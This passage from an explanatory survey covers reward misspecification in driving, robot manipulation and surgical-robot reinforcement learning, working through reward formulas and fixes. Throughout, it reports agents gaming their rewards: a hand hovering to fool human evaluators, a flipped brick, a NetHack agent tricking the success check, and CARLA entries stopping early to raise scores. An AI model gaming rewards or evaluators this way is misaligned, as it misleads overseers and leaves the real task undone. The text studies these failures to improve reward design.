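Once an agent has learned to drive, the designer looks for patterns of bad behaviour and tests whether the reward encourages them. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a trajectory that contains the behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove the behaviour, and calculating the return of both versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

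Suppose a reward subtracts half a point for each second of the trip and adds 1 point for each second with no other vehicle within 30 metres. The trained car waits on a quiet side road for 40 seconds, although it could safely have joined the main road after 5. The corrected trajectory is the same drive with the car joining at 5 seconds. If joining later changes nothing else, the car loses 17.5 points for the extra 35 seconds of trip time but gains 35 for being away from other vehicles, so the worse drive scores 17.5 points more than the corrected one.

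If the corrected drive had the higher return instead, the reward would already favour joining the road, and the designer should look for the fault in the training. The correction has to be small because two very different drives also differ in traffic, length and luck, any of which could explain the difference in return.

This test requires the designer to notice the bad behaviour first, but a subtle loophole may make every trip only slightly worse. The designer should also track a measure of utility that is not part of the reward, such as door-to-door time or a passenger's rating. If return keeps rising during training while this measure falls, the designer should look closely at drives from around that point. This comparison needs both numbers, but of the eight shaped-reward papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only three reported return. For the rest, a reader can't tell whether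 a car that often crashed had learned badly or had learned the behaviour its reward favoured.

### When agents grew stronger

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this divergence in four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID epidemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these environments, trained agents on each, and scored the agents with a true reward that the agents never received. They made the agents more capable mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger.

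In five of the nine cases, true reward fell as the agents' networks grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain network size, above which the agents behaved differently. Longer training, more precise actions and better observations also lowered true reward in the cases where the researchers tried them.

One of the sudden drops happened where cars join a highway from a ramp. The true reward favoured short commutes, but the proxy measured the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the highway traffic slightly, while those with large networks stopped on the ramp and never merged, so the traffic did not have to slow down.

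A hypothetical example shows how a reward for average speed can favor a car that doesn't merge. Suppose nine cars on the highway and one on the ramp each have a kilometre to go. If the tenth car merges, all ten drive at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds. If it stops on the ramp, the other nine drive at 30 metres per second, and the average speed rises from 25 to 27. But if the tenth car takes ten minutes to finish its trip, the average travel time rises from 40 to 90 seconds.

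The kind of flaw in a proxy seems to have affected whether it lowered true reward. Only one of the four proxies that measured the right things with the wrong weights did so, compared with four of the five that measured the wrong thing or measured it in only part of the road network. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a designer should consider what a reward measures before fine-tuning its weights.

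Pan and colleagues chose these flaws deliberately, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. Greater capability also helped in some cases. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, and larger networks flew better and earned more true reward. More worryingly, proxy and true reward were strongly correlated in most of the cases, including ones where true reward later fell. If a reward tracks utility among today's policies, that is therefore weak evidence that it will do so for a more capable policy.

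### What later work found

Later studies have found the same kind of failure with newer methods. Language models can now do the trial and error themselves. They write several reward functions, train a policy with each, and use the results to write better ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods and tested 30 design choices, of which only four clearly helped.

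The paper also examined whether high scores meant good behaviour. Of 67 policies that had learned to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but two of the researchers rated all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place, which few people would call walking, and these earned comparable reward. The benchmark's reward was therefore at fault, regardless of the learning algorithm.

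Dharna and colleagues collected 26 cases of surprising behaviour from across machine learning. In one, agents playing StarCraft II earned reward for damaging their enemies, so they let the enemies' shields recover and then damaged them again. They conclude that today's large models have not removed such failures and can make them worse. Because the collection gathers striking cases, it can't show how common such failures are.

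### Why no proxy is safe for every policy

A designer might hope to prove that a proxy has no loopholes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show that this is almost never possible. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite ways:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

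Here $J$ is a policy's expected return. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, so raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return.

Their theorem covers the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random. Over that set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if either reward gives every policy the same value. An agent learns nothing from a proxy that values every policy equally, so a useful unhackable proxy must rank policies exactly as the true reward does.

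A small example shows why the condition is so strict. Suppose one policy always arrives on time, another always arrives late and a third never sets off. Their true values are 10, 6 and 0, and the proxy ranks them in the same order with scores of 10, 4 and 0. A fourth policy tosses a coin before each trip to decide whether to arrive on time or never set off, so it averages 5 on both scales. The passenger is better off with the policy that is always late, which has a true value of 6, but the proxy scores it only 4, below the coin toss. If the coin can have any bias, the proxy can avoid every such reversal on this scale only by giving the late policy exactly 6.

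The paper proves the result for policies that make a fresh random choice at every step, which takes a longer argument. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score close to the best on the proxy. Limiting the choice to a finite list of policies avoids it, because there is then always an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. In the example, the proxy is harmless if someone chooses only among the first three policies.

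The theorem proves that a pair of wrongly ranked policies exists, but not that any particular car will drive badly. Training may not lead from the better policy to the worse one, and the difference between them may be small, as in the example, where the passenger loses 1 point out of 10. A pair counts even if the better policy is too complicated for any agent to find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They recommend validating a policy before deploying it, which for a car means testing the policy that will drive it.

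### When the benchmark is the target

Engineers compare driving systems using computed scores, which can also have loopholes. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) presents simulated drivers for testing self-driving cars, with settings that engineers can use to adjust how the simulated drivers behave. The speed setting uses a score that penalises speed, so slower drivers score higher. The researchers checked that the setting worked by measuring how much it raised the score.

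An early version of the system raised the score six times as much as the final version did, but 76% of its simulated drivers had stalled, and their average speed was 61% of that of the recorded human drivers. In the final version, the figure was 95%. The researchers discovered the problem because they also measured how many drivers had stopped, how fast the rest drove and how many left the road. The system generated these drivers with a model trained to produce realistic trajectories, without reinforcement learning, so a score can mislead engineers even when no agent has learned to maximise it.

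In CARLA's public driving competition, the people who built the cars found the loophole. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* describes a penalty that multiplies the score by a factor for every infraction:

$$\text{score} = \text{percentage of route completed} \times \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$, and $p_j$ is the factor for that type, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. Each infraction also reduces the points for distance the car has already covered. A car that stops halfway with no infractions scores 50, but one that finishes the route after hitting two vehicles scores only $100 \times 0.6^2 = 36$.

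Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out the best place to stop. If infractions multiply the score by a factor $I$ for each kilometre driven, then after $d$ kilometres of a route of length $L$ the expected score is about

$$100 \times \frac{d}{L} \times I^{\,d}, \qquad \text{which is highest at } d = -\frac{1}{\ln I}$$

Their own system had an $I$ of about 0.43, so it should have stopped after 1.18 km on routes that averaged 10.3 km. They made it stop after 1.5 km because these figures were estimates. On a public set of test routes, the system completed 69% of the distance and scored 0.96 when it didn't stop early. When it did, it completed 11% and scored 5.10.

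A system that stopped early came second in one track of the 2024 CARLA competition. No high-scoring entry completed more than about 18% of the distance, and Zimmerlin and colleagues infer that all of them stopped early, on purpose or in effect, though some may have got stuck. Under the formula, the benefit of stopping early also depends on the length of the route. On the 150-metre routes of another benchmark, Bench2Drive, stopping early would raise a car's score only if the car lost more than 99.8% of its score per kilometre.

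The organisers of the CARLA leaderboard confirmed that participants had learned to look for the best moment to stop, and changed the formula in March 2025. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the new penalty factor, in which each type of infraction has a coefficient $c_j$:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

Suppose a car's infractions add 1 to the sum for every kilometre of a 10 km route. The car scores 5 if it stops after 1 km and 9.1 if it finishes. At a steady rate of infractions, driving on always raises the score. Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, multiplying the distance completed by a penalty for infractions per kilometre. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses that version for long routes.

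The new formula still leaves a smaller loophole when the dangers are unevenly spread along the route. A car that drives the first half without an infraction has 50 points. If infractions in the second half add 3 to the sum, finishing lowers the score to 25. A team could therefore still gain if its system recognised a difficult stretch ahead and stopped before it, but the percentage of the route completed would show that the car had stopped early.

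## Robot tasks in which reward was earned without doing the job

Teams in the CARLA competition raised their scores by stopping the car early. Agents have also earned reward without doing the job in much smaller robot tasks, such as grasping an object or stacking two bricks, where it is easier to trace how each movement led to reward. Nearly all of these cases were in simulators.

### Rewards that depend on a camera or a GPS receiver

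Christiano's team trained simulated robots without writing a reward function. In Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, people watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip that looked closer to the goal. A neural network estimated a reward that would explain their choices. The agent trained on this estimate while people went on comparing new clips. The estimate is tied to people's choices by a formula for the probability that someone prefers clip 1 to clip 2:

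$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total estimated rewards for clips 1 and 2. If they are equal, the predicted probability that a person chooses clip 1 is 50%. If $R_1$ is 2 points higher, the probability is 88%. When people choose clip 1 more often than the formula predicts, training raises $R_1$ relative to $R_2$.

One task was to grasp an object with a simulated robot hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot instead held its hand in the camera's line of sight to the object, without gripping anything. The evaluators saw the scene from a single angle, and from there a hand in front of an object can look like a hand around it. They presumably preferred these clips to ones in which the hand visibly missed. This raised the estimated reward for hovering in front of the object, and the agent learned to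 do that because it is much easier than grasping.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a misleading camera angle produces the same wrong answer every time, so the network learns it as a preference and more comparisons would not have helped. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, and did not need to change the learning algorithm.

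Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical car with a faulty GPS receiver fails in a similar way, although no person judges its drives. Suppose the car earns 100 points when its receiver places it at the destination and loses 1 point per minute. A normal 30-minute trip earns 70 points. If the receiver wrongly shows the destination's coordinates at a tunnel entrance two minutes away, driving there earns 98. An agent that found the tunnel by chance during training could learn to go there on every trip.

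The designer could check the GPS position against the distance the wheels have covered. A second GPS receiver would help less, because it might fail at the same tunnel. Asking the passenger to confirm arrival would also work, since they would know at the tunnel entrance that the trip isn't over.

### Rewards that cover only part of the task

In Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each run lasted 7.5 seconds, divided into 150 steps. When the agent earned reward only for stacked bricks, it never learned the task, because random movements almost never stack anything. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for the earlier stages:

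| Stage reached | Reward at each step |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

The reward's designers reasoned that the brick could be 3 cm above the table only if the robot arm was holding it, so they gave the grasping reward when the brick reached that height. But one version of the reward measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, which *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) identifies as the bottom face. The agent flipped the brick over, which raised its bottom face, and collected the reward without picking the brick up.

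*Specification gaming* describes an agent that was meant to stack one brick on another but turned the brick over instead. According to the article, the reward was the height of the brick's bottom face, so it is puzzling that the agent didn't raise that face further by putting the upturned brick on top of the other one. Krakovna explained in a reply below the article that the reward was actually a fixed bonus for any height above 3 cm, so the agent would have earned no more for the harder movement.

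A better measuring point would prevent the flip. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also specifying that, in the finished stack, the brick's top face must be above its bottom face and its bottom face must align with the top of the other brick. Designers may leave out these conditions because they seem too obvious to mention.

Popov and colleagues also had an agent that picked up the brick correctly but didn't stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Suppose 100 steps remain, and the agent earns nothing for 10 steps while it releases the brick. Holding on earns 25 points, while trying to stack earns 90 if it works and, we can assume, nothing if the brick falls. Trying to stack then has the higher expected return only if the agent succeeds more than 28% of the time, which an agent early in training doesn't. The same calculation gives the success rate at which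 a car earns as much by driving as by staying parked.

The researchers got the arm to stack bricks by adding a reward that rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as it carried the first brick towards the second. They also trained it without the intermediate rewards by starting each run at a random point in a demonstration from a controller that could already do the task. Some runs therefore began with the brick almost in place, and the agent could discover the reward for stacking by chance. It learned the task from 1 million steps, less than an hour's work for 16 simulated robots. With no grasping reward, it had nothing to gain from flipping the brick or holding on to it. However, this method requires a controller or a person already able to do the task.

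Leaving something out of a reward can also damage real equipment. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment on a physical tokamak, a fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold hot plasma. A trained controller kept the plasma stable, but it used coils meant for another purpose and put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to use this strategy again because they feared it would eventually break the reactor.

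Unlike the arm that flipped the brick, this controller did the job its designers had set. But they hadn't specified that it should avoid straining the machine, which any engineer would have known to avoid without being told. They removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it. This fix avoids having to decide how heavily to penalize mechanical strain, but it works only when the controller never needs the forbidden action. A taxi's designer can't forbid hard braking, because the car sometimes needs it to avoid a crash.

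The rules that end a run can matter as much as the reward. Dharna and colleagues recount how Batra and colleagues searched for as many different ways as possible for a simulated humanoid to move forward. Batra's team classified each gait by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The standard version of the task stops the run when the robot's torso drops too low, but the team removed this rule to see what would happen. They had assumed that no gait could keep both feet off the ground all the time, but the robot fell over and pushed itself along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground.

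The researchers were looking for unusual movements, so for them this was a discovery. But a designer who wanted a walking robot could get the same result by removing the rule to give the robot more freedom. The rule had excluded a class of movements that the description of the gait allowed.

### Rewards that add up over time

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In early experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle went round in circles near its starting point.

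Suppose an agent riding a bicycle earns 1 point for every metre it gets closer to a goal 1,000 metres away. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. If the agent instead rides in a circle 60 metres across, it gets about 60 metres closer during half of each lap and moves the same distance back during the other half. With no penalty for moving away, each lap earns about 60 points, so 17 laps earn more than reaching the goal. If the agent also loses 1 point for every metre it moves away, the gains and losses cancel over each lap. The same cancellation makes potential-based shaping safe, and it would also have removed the gain from circling in the boat race.

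A later case involved a tool for finding safety flaws. In Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, the agent controlled a simulated factory worker and searched for ways of walking that would make a mobile robot hit the worker. The robot was simulated too, but it ran the control code of a real one. In most of the tests it also had a laser scanner that triggered an emergency stop when someone came too close. At each step, the agent earned:

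| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot and the worker are in contact | 100 to 200, depending on their speeds |
| They are not in contact, and the robot is moving | $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance between them in metres |
| They are not in contact, and the robot is standing still | 0 |

The small reward for being near the moving robot was meant to guide the agent towards a collision. Instead, the agent often learned to walk in front of the robot, trigger an emergency stop, and step out of the scanner's range. This restarted the robot, which had to be moving for the agent to earn the reward. The agent repeated this until the run reached its 30-second limit.

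Suppose there are 20 steps per second, and the worker spends half of the 30-second run one metre from the moving robot. The agent earns 0.37 points on each of those 300 steps, or about 110 in total. A slow collision earns little more than 100 and ends the run. The agent can also repeat the near misses reliably, whereas it may search for a long time without finding a collision. But a collision is more useful to the engineers because it reveals a flaw, while they learn almost nothing from the hundredth near miss of the same kind.

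Huck and colleagues first tried ending a run if the worker stayed in the scanner's range for too long. This reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. They then replaced the sum of the rewards with the highest risk reached during the run:

$$G = \max_k \; \text{risk}(k)$$

The agent receives this number at the last step and no reward before then. In the example, 15 seconds of near misses now earns 0.37 points instead of 110, while a slow collision still earns about 100. The researchers found no reward hacking in the runs that used the new reward, and these runs took 19% to 61% less computing time. The agent found more collisions than random walking did in 24 of 27 comparisons, up from 19 with the summed reward.

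The new reward still didn't measure everything the engineers wanted. They needed to find different kinds of collision, but the agent could earn the maximum by repeatedly causing the same severe one. In four of nine set-ups, the agent found more kinds of collision than random walking did, and in one it found fewer. The new reward also suits testing better than driving. If a taxi's return depended only on the riskiest moment of the trip, an agent that had already had one near miss would lose nothing by having 50 more that were no worse.

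### What a collection of cases can establish

A single example can prove that a particular flaw can produce a particular behaviour. Several of these cases also include a formula, so a reader can check why the behaviour earned reward. Similar results from different methods are further evidence that the learning algorithm is not the cause. Dharna and colleagues compare the humanoid that slid on its hips with a six-legged robot that was trained by an evolutionary algorithm and moved upside down, also without using its feet.

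These examples don't show how often rewards fail. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 by 2020, but people submit surprising failures rather than robots that worked as intended, so we don't know how many projects the failures came from. The list also leaves out failures that nobody noticed. Huck and colleagues saw the behaviour frequently in 81 tests, but they studied only one robot and do not claim that their findings hold in general.

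The robot cases that Dharna and colleagues collected all date from before 2025, so they are weak evidence about newer training methods. The 2026 comparison described earlier, of methods that use language models to write rewards, is more informative because it reports how many policies it examined. But its nine unnatural humanoid policies scored highly on the benchmark's own reward, so they do not show how often rewards written by language models fail.

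Researchers found most of these failures by watching what the agent did, so the cases don't show that such failures would get past a company's tests. Anyone who asked the hovering hand to lift the object would have seen the problem at once, and a test drive would expose a car that stopped at the tunnel. A failure that appears only in rare situations would be harder to catch.

Tests with a weak agent can also miss a loophole that a stronger one finds. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent trained to play the dungeon game NetHack, partly with a reward based on a language model's judgement of progress. Its task was to reach a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon. Instead, it stayed on the first level and ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which make other monsters change their appearance at random. When a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the game's check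 recorded a success, which happened in 40% of attempts. Earlier algorithms had attempted the same task without finding this loophole.

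## Writing a reward for robotic surgery

Most robots in operating theatres have no reward function, because a surgeon controls every movement. Almost a quarter of US operations use such robots, according to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025). News reports can make robots seem more autonomous than they are. In July 2026, US researchers used a Chinese humanoid robot to remove a pig's gallbladder, but surgeons steered it remotely (Shi, *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery*, 2026).

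### How much autonomy hospitals allow

Researchers grade surgical robots from level 0 (no autonomy) to level 5 (full autonomy). At level 1 the robot only assists a surgeon, and at level 3 it can perform a task by itself while a surgeon watches and can step in. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) graded the robots that the US regulator cleared from 2015 to 2023. According to a summary in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026), 86% of these 49 robots were at level 1, three were at level 3 and none was higher.

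Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, place some existing machines at level 4: lasers that reshape the eye, robots that mill bone to fit an implant, and radiosurgery machines that deliver a planned dose to a target in the brain. Each machine alters the tissue by itself after the surgeon has set or approved the plan. The disagreement seems to be mostly about where one level ends and the next begins. All these machines follow a programmed sequence, so none learned its task from a reward.

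A programmed sequence works well on bone, which keeps its shape while the robot cuts. Soft tissue stretches, slips and bleeds, so researchers want robots that can learn to handle it. Shahid and colleagues reviewed 220 studies of learning methods for surgical robots, from a search that ran to March 2026. Most of the evidence came from simulators, and they found no report of a reinforcement learning agent operating autonomously on a living person.

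### Robots that copy surgeons

Two of the most advanced demonstrations on real hardware used imitation learning, so they had no reward function. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to do part of a gallbladder removal. It succeeded without human intervention on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, which were outside the body and new to the robot. The robot did only the clipping and cutting steps, after training on about 18,000 demonstrations from more than 30 other gallbladders (*SRT-H* project web page, 2025). It took longer than a surgeon would, but The Independent reported that the results were comparable.

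Eight successes are encouraging but too few to show that the failure rate is low. A robot that failed on 31% of gallbladders would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

Some of the demonstrations started from a mistake, such as a missed grasp, and showed the robot how to recover. Recovery matters in a long procedure because one uncorrected error can spoil all the later steps. One policy observes the operation and outputs instructions in words, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a second policy turns them into movements.

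In *SutureBot*, Haworth, Chen and colleagues (2025) show how quickly such errors add up. They recorded 1,890 demonstrations of suturing on a practice pad, using a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot, and trained four models on them. The best model picked up the needle in nine of ten attempts, pushed it through the wound in eight, pulled it out in four and tied the knot in nine. It completed three of ten full stitches without help. That is close to the 26% (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9) one would expect if the steps failed independently. When the researchers changed the wound shape, the lighting or the tools, it completed none.

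A robot trained by imitation depends on its teachers' demonstrations. Training it by reward instead lets it practise on thousands of simulated wounds that nobody has stitched, but someone must first write a reward that specifies what makes a good stitch.

### A reward for cutting along a line

The most detailed published example is *LapGym* (Scheikl, Gyenes and colleagues, 2023), a set of 12 simulated tasks for keyhole surgery. Many of the tasks come from exercises surgeons use in training. The reward at each step is a weighted sum, like most driving rewards.

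In one task, the agent controls a pair of scissors and has to cut along a line drawn on a cloth without damaging the rest. The default weights are:

| What the simulator measures | Weight |
|---|---|
| Distance from the scissors to the line | −1 |
| Change in that distance | −500 |
| Change in the share of the line cut | 10 |
| Cutting outside the line | −0.1 |
| The simulation becoming unstable | −0.0001 |
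| Completing the task | 50 |
| Cutting on the line; share of the line cut so far | 0 |
| Moves that would leave the workspace or exceed the instrument's limits | 0 |
| Failing to pivot the instrument at the point where it enters the body | 0 |

The change in distance to the line is multiplied by −500, so the agent gains reward by approaching the line and loses the same amount by backing away the same distance. It therefore can't accumulate reward by circling the way the simulated bicycle did.

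The reward penalizes cutting outside the line only slightly. An agent that completes the task earns at least 8.5 points for cutting the line and 50 for finishing. If the simulator counts each wrong cut once, 20 wrong cuts subtract only 2 points from that total of at least 58.5. The distance terms also help keep the scissors near the line, but they treat a harmless movement above the cloth much like one that ruins the cloth.

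Scheikl and colleagues describe negative rewards for collisions and for leaving the workspace as safety measures. In the cutting task, however, leaving the workspace has a default weight of 0, so the agent receives no penalty for it unless the user changes the weight. This may matter less than it seems, because the term covers an action that "would have violated the workspace", which suggests that the simulator blocks the move. A penalty would then only discourage the agent from trying.

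### The last 15% of the cut

The task counts as complete when the agent has cut 85% of the line. Scheikl and colleagues don't explain why they chose 85%, and users can change the threshold. A threshold of 100% would probably make training much harder, since missing one sliver of simulated cloth would make an otherwise good cut count as a failure.

But the run ends as soon as the agent reaches the threshold, so it can earn nothing for the remaining 15%. An agent that has learned this task perfectly will stop with part of the line uncut, and a surgeon can't lift out tissue that is still attached along 15% of its edge. The reward also doesn't depend on where the uncut part is, although one strip at the end would be easier to deal with than a dozen small bridges of tissue along the line.

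The threshold also doesn't measure damage to the rest of the cloth. An agent that cuts 85% of the line and slashes the cloth elsewhere still completes the task. In the tests, agents succeeded about 95% of the time when the line was always the same and 50% to 60% when it varied, but these rates don't measure how much of the surrounding cloth the agents cut.

### How much a wrong cut costs

In another LapGym task, the agent has to cut highlighted ropes with an electrically heated hook and leave the other ropes alone. Scheikl and colleagues compare this to freeing the gallbladder from the liver, where the surgeon cuts strands of connective tissue between the two organs. A cut in the gallbladder can leak bile into the abdomen, and a cut in the liver bleeds.

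The agent gains 5 points for each correct rope and 10 for finishing. It loses 5 for each wrong rope and 20 if it cuts so many wrong ropes that it can no longer finish. Suppose there are five ropes and the agent has to cut three. If it also cuts the other two by mistake, it still earns 15 − 10 + 10 = 15 points, compared with 0 for doing nothing, and the attempt counts as a success. This calculation leaves out a small term for moving towards the rope.

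The indifference point used for driving rewards applies here too. A perfect attempt earns 25 points, and an attempt that fails after three wrong cuts earns −35. The agent therefore does as well by cutting as by doing nothing if it succeeds 58% of the time:

$$25p - 35(1-p) = 0, \qquad p = \tfrac{35}{60} \approx 0.58$$

In a hospital, though, the robot can usually stop and let the surgeon take over, so the patient still gets the operation. If handing over is worth 20 points, the required success rate rises to 92%. A designer who leaves out this option makes the agent too willing to go ahead when it is unsure.

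A third task, in which the agent grasps and lifts a gallbladder before touching a marked point with the hook, gives 200 points for success and subtracts 0.1 when the hook touches the liver. At those weights, one success offsets the penalty for 2,000 contacts. Scheikl and colleagues meant these defaults as a starting point for comparing learning algorithms, so the weights don't reflect a judgement about how much harm to the liver matters. But a researcher who reuses them without checking will train an agent that has little incentive to avoid touching the liver.

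### When finishing the job loses reward

Scheikl and colleagues also found reward hacking in a task where the agent has to tie off a tube by slipping a loop of thread over it, moving the loop to a marked ring and pulling the loop tight. To help the agent learn, the reward includes points for how well the loop overlaps the mark. If the weight on overlap is too high, the agent holds the loop over the mark and never tightens it, because tightening would complete the task and end the run.

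Suppose perfect overlap earns 1 point per step and 400 steps remain. With the discount factor of 0.995 used in LapGym's experiments, holding the loop in place is worth about 173 points. Tightening it earns 100 points immediately and nothing afterwards. Tightening would be worth more only if overlap earned less than about 0.58 points per step. The simulated arm that held on to a brick instead of stacking it had the same incentive.

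A small penalty for each step would make waiting less attractive, but the designer would then have another weight to set. Scheikl and colleagues also point to a method that gradually reduces the extra rewards during training until only the reward for success remains. The extra rewards guide the agent early in training, and by the end it gains nothing by holding the loop open. A habit learned early may persist, so the designer should check the agent again after the last reduction.

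### Ending the run at a safety violation

In early LapGym experiments, stopping a run as soon as the agent did something dangerous made learning more likely to fail. Scheikl and colleagues presume that stopping early made reward hacking easier, but they do not report testing this.

Suppose an untrained agent loses 1 point per step because its scissors are far from the line, and 300 steps remain. If it continues without improving, it will lose about 156 points after discounting. If a safety violation subtracts 20 points and ends the run, the agent scores higher by committing one immediately.

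The same rule discourages violations when the agent expects to earn points, as a car does when it is rewarded for covering the route. Before using this rule, a designer needs to check whether an untrained agent's future rewards are positive or negative. In LapGym, the rope task can end early in failure, but every other task ends early only when the agent succeeds.

As in driving, large penalties from the start can stop an untrained agent from exploring. This is especially likely when right and wrong actions look alike, as they do when the scissors are a millimetre from the line. Scheikl and colleagues suggest the same remedy, increasing safety penalties step by step during training. This doesn't remove loopholes created by a bonus, such as the one in the loop task.

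### A reward for suturing

Suturing has several stages, and a good movement in one can be a bad movement in the next. Mussin, Ou and Tavakoli (2026), in *Simulation of Surgical Suturing Using Position-Based Dynamics and the Material Point Method*, therefore wrote a separate reward for each of three phases: inserting the needle, driving it through the tissue and pulling it out. Only the reward for the current phase counts:

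$$r^{(1)} = -w_e\, d_{\text{entry}} + b_e I_{\text{entry}}$$

$$r^{(2)} = w_\theta\,\theta + \frac{w_x}{d_{\text{exit}}} + b_x I_{\text{exit}} - w_T\,\lVert v_{\text{trans}}\rVert$$

$$r^{(3)} = b_n I_{\text{finished}}$$

Here $d_{\text{entry}}$ and $d_{\text{exit}}$ are the distances from the needle's tip to the marks where it should enter and leave the tissue. Each $I$ is 1 when the needle has reached that stage and 0 otherwise, and the $w$ and $b$ terms are weights and bonuses. The angle $\theta$ is how far the tip has turned from the entry mark around the centre of the needle's curve. The last term in the driving phase penalises sliding the needle through the tissue instead of rotating it along its arc.

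The printed formula and the accompanying text give the angle term opposite signs. The formula rewards a larger angle, which makes sense because the tip has to move away from the entry mark. The text describes minimising the angle, which would encourage the needle to stay where it went in. Only the code could show which version the agents trained on.

The driving phase could also reward the agent for stopping just short of the exit mark. Suppose $w_x$ is 1 and the agent holds the tip 0.1 units from the mark. It earns 10 points at every decision, which is worth about 200 points with the paper's discount factor of 0.95. Once the tip reaches the exit, these points stop, and the last phase rewards only finishing. The agent would therefore do better by stopping short unless the bonuses for reaching the exit and finishing were together worth more than 200 points. Mussin and colleagues don't report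 their weights, so readers can't check this. Their agents usually pulled the needle out, so the problem can't have been severe.

In 100 trials, the needle entered within the strictest limit, 0.075 units from its mark, 80 times and came out within the same distance of the exit mark 68 times. The block of tissue was 2 units wide, so the limit would be 1.5 mm on a block 4 cm wide. Mussin and colleagues attribute the lower exit score mainly to the camera, which can't see the needle inside the tissue. The best model in *SutureBot* was also less accurate at the exit on a real practice pad, with an average error of 1.5 mm going in and 2.6 mm coming out.

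This is still a small part of suturing. The needle moves without a robot arm to hold it and stays in one plane. The agent doesn't pass the needle from one gripper to another or tie a knot. The reward also doesn't include the force on the tissue, although the simulator calculates contact between the tissue and the thread. An agent could tear the tissue while placing the needle perfectly and lose no points for the tear itself.

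### What the patient needs

All these rewards depend on what a simulator or sensor can measure within minutes: whether the robot finished, how long it took, how far the instrument travelled and how hard it pulled. The patient cares whether the wound bleeds or leaks, whether a tumour comes back and whether the organ works a year later.

The two sets of measurements can conflict. A longer path may take the instrument safely around a blood vessel. Less force usually does less damage to tissue, but a knot tied with too little force can come loose. Haworth and colleagues measured where the needle went in and out and whether the robot completed each step. They acknowledge that future work needs to consider bite depth (how much tissue the stitch catches), tissue trauma and thread tension, which probably matter more for healing.

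Even among the quick measurements, one can improve while another gets worse. When Haworth and colleagues marked the target points on the camera image, one model's average insertion error fell from 3.2 mm to 1.3 mm, but it pulled the needle through in seven of ten attempts, down from nine without the marks. Ten attempts are too few to show that the marks caused the drop. If they did, a designer has to decide how many more unfinished stitches to accept for a 2 mm gain in accuracy, which depends on the tissue.

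One could instead wait and reward the agent for the patient's recovery, but this would require too many patients to be practical. Suppose 5% of operations leak under one policy and 4% under another. Detecting the difference reliably, by the usual statistical standards, would take about 6,700 operations with each policy. Learning takes even more attempts than testing. A full LapGym training run has 10 million steps, which is at least 20,000 attempts at the cutting task. A simulator can supply the attempts, but these simulators stop when the task ends and do not model weeks of healing.

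Hospital records contain real outcomes, but learning from them can also go wrong. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) discusses an agent that learned from past patients' records how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The goal was survival, but the reward also penalised a high or rising score for organ failure. The agent recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients.

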